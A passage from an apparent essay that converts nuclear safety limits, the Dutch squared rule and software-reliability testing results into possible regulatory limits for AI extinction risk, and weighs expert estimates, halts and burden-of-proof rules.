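A separate allowance for each reactor makes sense because every extra reactor produces extra electricity, and because few people live close to more than one plant. Neither reason applies well to AI. A fiftieth model may add little to what the first forty-nine can do, and the worst failure of any of them could affect everyone on Earth. With an allowance per model, a company could also increase its total allowance by splitting one model into five. For harm on the scale of extinction, a single allowance for all AI seems more faithful to the nuclear limit, although somebody would have to divide it among rival developers in different countries.

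Models are also harder to count than reactors. An operator can shut down an old reactor, but people may keep using a model indefinitely once its developer has published it for download. If developers published fifty such models a year, each with its own allowance of one in a million a year, there would be 500 after ten years, with a combined risk of 5 × 10⁻⁴ a year. Giving each copy its own allowance would be absurd, because a popular model might run as a million copies at once, and the limit would then permit one catastrophe a year on average.

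### From a large release to extinction

The guideline limits how often large releases happen and does not say how many people they kill. A regulator has to assume a death toll, say 1,000, and then decide how much rarer an event that kills all eight billion people should be. If both events should cause the same number of expected deaths, the limit for extinction is

10⁻⁶ × 1,000 / (8 × 10⁹) ≈ 10⁻¹³ a year

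If the permitted frequency should fall with the square of the death toll, the limit is

10⁻⁶ × (1,000 / (8 × 10⁹))² ≈ 10⁻²⁰ a year

The table adds two other possibilities, leaving the figure at one in a million or using the exponent of 1.2 from the NRC advisory committee's 1980 proposal.

| Rule | Yearly limit for extinction | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|
| No adjustment for severity | 10⁻⁶ | 8,000 |
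| Equal expected deaths | 1.25 × 10⁻¹³ | 0.001 |
| Deaths raised to the power of 1.2 | 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.00004 |
| Deaths squared | 1.6 × 10⁻²⁰ | 0.0000000001 |

Applying the one-in-a-million figure to extinction without adjusting it allows eight million times as many expected deaths as the guideline allows from one reactor. The figure was strict because of how the guideline related risk to harm, and quoting it as the nuclear standard for extinction ignores that relation.

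The adjusted limits are so low that they are hard to relate to any familiar timescale. A frequency of 1.6 × 10⁻²⁰ a year is one event in more than four billion times the age of the universe.

The results also depend on the assumed 1,000 deaths. If a large release killed 10 people, the limits for equal and squared deaths would fall to about 10⁻¹⁵ and 10⁻²⁴. If it killed 100,000, they would rise to about 10⁻¹¹ and 10⁻¹⁶. So people who accept the nuclear guideline but think nuclear accidents kill few people should want a stricter limit for AI, because in their view regulators already demand one in a million for a fairly small harm.

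AI could also cause disasters much smaller than extinction, so a faithful conversion would produce a line on an F-N chart. For an event that kills a million people, the limit would be 10⁻⁹ a year if expected deaths are held equal and 10⁻¹² a year under the squared rule.

### The Dutch squared rule

Dutch authorities have set risk limits for chemical plants using a rule that squares the death toll. For a single installation, the limit is F = 10⁻³/N², where F is the yearly frequency of accidents that kill N or more people. A plant may have an accident that kills 10 or more people at most once in 100,000 years, and one that kills 100 or more at most once in 10 million years.

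According to TU Delft, the usual reason is public aversion to accidents that kill many people at once. Momal reports in *Estimating Farmer's risk aversion* that Farmer's early work on reactor safety already included a form of risk aversion.

Dutch flood-defence advisers proposed a method that leads to a squared rule by calculation. They wanted to limit the expected number of deaths in the whole country each year plus three times its standard deviation, a measure of how much the toll varies from year to year. Suppose the country has M independent plants, each with a yearly chance p of an accident that kills N people. For rare disasters the variation is much larger than the average, so the condition is roughly

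3 × N × √(M × p) ≤ D

where D is the national allowance. Solving for p gives

p ≤ D² / (9 × M × N²)

The permitted chance p falls with the square of N because the standard deviation grows in proportion to N but only with the square root of p. With 1,000 plants and an allowance of three deaths a year, the formula reproduces the Dutch line exactly. The line is therefore consistent with a principle, but this gives little reason to think that three deaths is the right allowance.

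Applying the Dutch line directly to eight billion deaths gives a limit of 1.6 × 10⁻²³ a year. But the allowance behind that line was for a country of 17 million people with 1,000 plants. If the allowance grew in proportion to the world's population, and all AI counted as one plant, the same formula would give about 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁵ a year, which is more than 200 million times looser. Dutch officials have proposed neither figure. The standard deviation is also a strange measure for extinction, because it describes how far a bad year differs from ordinary ones, and extinction would leave no later years to compare.

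The rule is also less binding than it looks. TU Delft describes it as a reference value, and officials must justify approving a plant whether its risk is above or below that value. According to *impact van de omgevingswet op externe veiligheid*, a document from the Dutch public safety institute NIPV, a newer planning law keeps the limit on individual risk but replaces the assessment of societal risk with zones around sites where a fire, explosion or toxic cloud could cause harm. The province of South Holland has written the old reference value into its own rules, according to a comparison it published.

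Specialists disagree about the rule's merits. Risktec's *Societal risk criteria*, an article from a safety consultancy, calls it restrictive enough to raise doubts. The Dutch government itself treats floods differently, and its cost-benefit analyses for them count a thousand deaths in one disaster as a thousand times as bad as one death. *How safe is safe enough?*, a study that compares the two policies, warns that demanding uniform criteria for societal risk confuses fairness with efficiency. Anyone who wants to apply the squared rule to AI therefore has to explain why the risk from AI is more like that from a chemical plant than that from a flood.

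### Testing for one in a million

Having chosen a figure, a regulator would need evidence that developers meet it. The simplest method is to run a system and see whether it causes a catastrophe. If the true rate is λ a year, the chance of seeing no catastrophe in T years is e^(−λT). To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in a million, the test must last until that chance would be only 5% at a rate of one in a million:

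T = ln(20) / 10⁻⁶ ≈ 3 million system-years

Fifty models with the same failure rate would have to run for 60,000 years without a catastrophe. For the limit based on equal expected deaths, the test would take 24 trillion system-years. Running a million copies of one model would not shorten the test if the limit applies to the model as a whole, because a million copies running for a year count as one model-year. Developers also replace their models often, and each new version restarts the test.

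Engineers faced a milder form of this problem when they began to use computers to control flight. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system that may fail at most once in a billion ten-hour flights. Testing one such system until it failed would take more than a million years on average, and testing 10,000 at once would still take 114 years. A convincing estimate would take even longer, because a single failure gives little information about the rate.

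A different statistical method does not avoid the problem. *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) considers an observer with no prior opinion about a program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing. The observer should give it an even chance of running for another 1,000 hours without failing. To give it an even chance of a billion failure-free hours, the observer would first need to see a billion of them, which would take about 114,000 years. A shorter test would be enough only if the observer had strong grounds for confidence before it began.

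Fixing faults as they appear helps less and less, because the most frequent faults tend to appear first. In one command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini describe, the average time between failures rose less than fourfold from the 40th failure to the 130th, while total testing time rose nearly twelvefold. Butler and Finelli extended such a trend for six programs and calculated that finding the last fault that had to be removed would alone have taken between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program.

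Littlewood and Strigini also examined other grounds for confidence:

- A good record helps only modestly. If ten out of ten earlier projects met the standard, the eleventh has an 11-in-12 chance of meeting it, on their simplest assumptions.
- Separate teams can write several versions of a program so that one catches another's errors, but different versions tend to fail on the same difficult inputs.
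- A mathematical proof applies to a formal description of the program and its surroundings, which may leave out something important about the real world.

Butler and Finelli found an exception. If a program receives only one input a month, and engineers can test each input in a tenth of a second, they can reach the same standard in about 16 days. This exception might cover a simple shutdown mechanism that operators rarely use, but it does not cover an AI model that answers questions all day.

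Regulators responded by treating software differently from other equipment. The aviation limit of 10⁻⁹ per flight-hour excluded software faults, according to Littlewood and Strigini. The certification rules for aircraft software set no numerical failure rate because their drafters did not trust the methods for estimating one. The rules covered how manufacturers should develop and document programs. Under British nuclear guidance, designers could never assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 times it was needed. AI is also software, so this limit of 10⁻⁴ is arguably a closer nuclear precedent than the limit on large releases.

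Levy and Perl defend the aviation approach by pointing out that no recorded commercial crash has been attributed to a failure of software certified under these rules. This claim depends on what counts as a software failure. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, the flight-control software largely did what its designers had specified, but the specification was dangerous. AI developers have an even harder problem because nobody can write a complete specification of how a general-purpose model should behave.

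Two decades after their first paper, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) found in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that the basic problem remained. Faster computers had made very long simulated tests practical, but engineers then had to worry about whether the simulation was realistic and the program checking the answers was correct. Requirements had also become stricter. The protection system of a reactor design proposed for Britain had to fail at most once in a billion demands, compared with once in ten million for Sizewell B twenty years earlier. Littlewood and Strigini also rejected the idea of one fixed limit to what engineers can show, because what they can show depends on the system and the available evidence.

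### How nuclear engineers avoid the wait

Nuclear engineers estimate the likelihood of rare accidents from the failure rates of parts that fail often enough to measure. They use event trees, which start with a fault such as a power cut and follow what happens as each safety system works or fails. They also use fault trees, which start with a failure and trace its possible causes. Jackson and colleagues say the NRC's 1975 study of reactor safety was the first large-scale use of both methods.

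In an invented example, a plant loses outside power once in ten years. Each of its two backup generators fails to start once in 100 attempts, and if both fail, there is a one-in-ten chance that radioactivity escapes through the containment building:

0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 10⁻⁶ a year

Engineers can check each of these numbers without waiting for a disaster. About 300 successful starts in a row show with 95% confidence that a generator fails less than once in 100 attempts. They can calculate the figure for the containment building using physical models of heat and pressure, supported by experiments.

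The multiplication is valid only if the generators fail independently. If one in ten failures has a cause that disables both generators, such as a flood, the estimate rises about tenfold, to 10⁻⁵. Testing each generator separately might never reveal such a shared cause. The nuclear method therefore relies on many short tests, and on a judgement that engineers have understood how the parts depend on one another, instead of a test lasting millions of years.

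### What AI risk models can supply

AI models do not have parts that engineers can test in this way. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos et al., 2025) explains that developers produce a model by adjusting billions or trillions of numbers to fit data, not by assembling components they designed and understand. They therefore have no complete blueprint of how it works.

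Physical systems also tend to respond smoothly to change. A bridge that can carry 100 tonnes can normally carry 50. Levy and Perl cite research in which leading language models switched between refusing and complying with harmful requests 5 to 20% of the time after minor changes in wording or format. Testing a model on one version of a request may therefore reveal little about how it will respond to a slightly different version.

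Touzet and colleagues found that nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations all combine firm guarantees against unacceptable events with probability estimates for other risks. They want the same approach for AI, but they acknowledge that firm guarantees are difficult because current models are opaque, and they call for research into models whose safety developers could prove. According to Levy and Perl, such proofs are a long way off because exact methods for verifying neural networks become impractical beyond a few thousand artificial neurons, far fewer than today's large models contain.

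Researchers can still model how AI might lead to harm. Jackson and colleagues compare two approaches. One describes scenarios step by step and estimates the likelihood and damage of each. The other uses Bayesian networks, diagrams in which the probability of each event depends on the events that lead to it. This lets analysts update the whole estimate when new evidence arrives. A network can also represent that an attacker who gets through the first defence is more likely to get through the second. But experts have to supply many of the probabilities, and they find it difficult to calibrate them well. Jackson and colleagues also describe an adaptation of nuclear methods that places risks in broad bands and records the assumptions behind them, which seems more honest than giving a precise figure.

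Estimates are uncertain even for a harm as common as cyberattacks. Anterola and colleagues start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Losses reported to the FBI in 2024 came to only $16.6 billion. Anterola and colleagues have the strongest evidence for total damage and the weakest for how much developers reduce the danger by restricting access to a model. If the cost of cybercrime, which happens every day, is uncertain by a factor of ten, an estimate for extinction, which has no past cases, will be much less certain.

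Levy and Perl's own method can bound some kinds of error. It makes small random changes to a system's inputs and estimates how often they cause a mistake. On a network of 300 artificial neurons, the estimates were within 1% of the exact answer, which researchers could calculate for that network. But the method assumes that the system's confidence scores follow a bell curve, at least after adjustment. It also leaves out deliberate misuse, so it can't be used to estimate how likely a language model is to help someone build a weapon.

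These methods can help regulators see which safeguards matter most and compare rough estimates of different dangers. They cannot yet show that a developer meets a limit of one in a million, let alone one in ten trillion.

### Comparing the limit with expert estimates

Without a risk model, a regulator might turn to expert opinion. In the 2023 survey that the MIRI engineer cited, the lower of the two median estimates of extinction risk from AI was 5%. Spread evenly over a century, that is about 5 × 10⁻⁴ a year, which is 500 times the unadjusted limit of one in a million for all AI and about four billion times the limit based on equal expected deaths. A 5% total risk would satisfy even the unadjusted limit only if it were spread over about 51,000 years.

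The survey measures opinion, which nobody can check against past extinctions. It is also three years old, and AI systems have changed a great deal since then. But even if the experts' median estimate were a hundred times too high, the risk would still be about five times the unadjusted limit.

A better reason for caution is that the comparison is between expert opinion about AI and a design goal for reactors. Experts estimating the danger from AI can allow for causes that nobody has thought of, while a nuclear risk assessment covers only the accidents its authors modelled. The world's reactors have had about two large releases in 20,000 reactor-years. That rate, 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year, is a hundred times the guideline for new designs. The survey's yearly figure for AI is about five times the reactors' actual rate, but the gap grows to a factor of about 40 million once severity is taken into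 account.

### A hidden ban or a reason to stop

If no developer of a highly capable model could show that it complied, the limit would amount to a ban. Some people would conclude that the limit must be wrong, and others that development should stop.

The MIRI engineer supports stopping, arguing that a mature industry would halt operations immediately if it faced a credible risk of this size. Senior experts would then work on the problem until their estimates of the risk were far lower, and write detailed safety cases defending the assumptions behind those estimates. On this view, a limit that current developers can't meet is working as intended, just as a refinery's limit works when it prevents an unsafe plant from starting.

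A critic can reply that the limit would reject safe models along with dangerous ones. Littlewood and Strigini thought that engineers who built an extremely reliable system would not know they had succeeded until after a great deal of use. Even a perfectly safe model would lack three million years of test results. The same standard would have ruled out the first nuclear power stations, since the NRC had no way to calculate a reactor's overall risk until 1975.

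That is a strong objection to using the number as a test, but it does not show that developers should be free to continue, because being unable to measure a model's risk does not make the model safer. The comparison with early reactors is also incomplete. Engineers learned from nuclear accidents because most of the world survived them, but an accident that caused extinction would leave no one to learn from it.

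The limit would ban only AI models capable enough to make a catastrophe plausible. A spam filter would pass because it has no plausible way to kill millions of people, and a regulator could see that without a long test. In practice, the limit would help set a capability threshold, much as Koessler and colleagues recommend.

The engineer estimates that the risk would stay above three in a million even after a halt, so stopping would also fail the standard. A government cannot choose between options by using a limit that all of them exceed. The better argument for stopping is that it would reduce the risk by a factor of ten or more with acceptable downsides, and a government can consider that argument without any nuclear figure.

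The losses from a halt would depend largely on how long it lasted. If researchers learned to build provably safe models within ten years, the halt could end then. If governments waited for proof and the field advanced as slowly as software verification did between 1993 and 2011, the halt could last for decades.

Littlewood and Strigini describe a third possibility. When engineers can't show that a system meets a strict requirement, the authorities can openly set a looser one, at least at first, and defend it as a political decision about acceptable risk. That would be more honest than keeping the strict requirement and accepting evidence that can't show the system meets it. It would also require governments to say how much risk they were accepting on behalf of people who had not agreed to it.

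### Borrowing the method without the number

AI regulators can adopt much of nuclear practice without adopting its numerical limits. The most important part is that the burden of proof falls on the company, which has to show that a reactor is safe before running it. For AI, missing evidence would then count against releasing a model.

Independent review is the next most useful thing to borrow. Touzet and colleagues suggest that developers build the risk models, independent experts audit them, and regulators compare the results with a limit set in advance. Review would help even if the limit were very rough, because outsiders could find a missing scenario or an unjustified assumption.

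Developers could also report risk as refineries do. The MIRI engineer describes companies telling decision-makers how large a risk would be if nothing were done, what they plan to do about it, and how much risk would remain. The engineer says no major AI company has published anything close to a concrete estimate of the remaining risk. Publishing a range and the assumptions behind it would be enough to let others challenge the estimate.

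The British cap on claims about nuclear software would also be useful for AI. Suppose a developer uses two filters to block dangerous requests and says that each misses one in 1,000. Multiplying the two rates implies that one dangerous request in a million gets past both. But if a tenth of the requests that get past the first filter also get past the second, the true rate is one in 10,000. A regulator could refuse to accept the one-in-a-million figure until the developer had shown that the filters failed independently.

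A burden of proof also needs a standard of proof, or reviewers could always demand more evidence or accept almost anything. The US National Academies have recommended that software developers make explicit claims about dependability, which gives reviewers something definite to check. A developer might claim, for example, that an AI safeguard fails against fewer than one in 1,000 attacks of a specified kind. If testers made about 3,000 independent attacks of that kind and none succeeded, the results would support the claim with 95% confidence. The same results would be much weaker evidence about an attacker who tried something the testers had not thought of.
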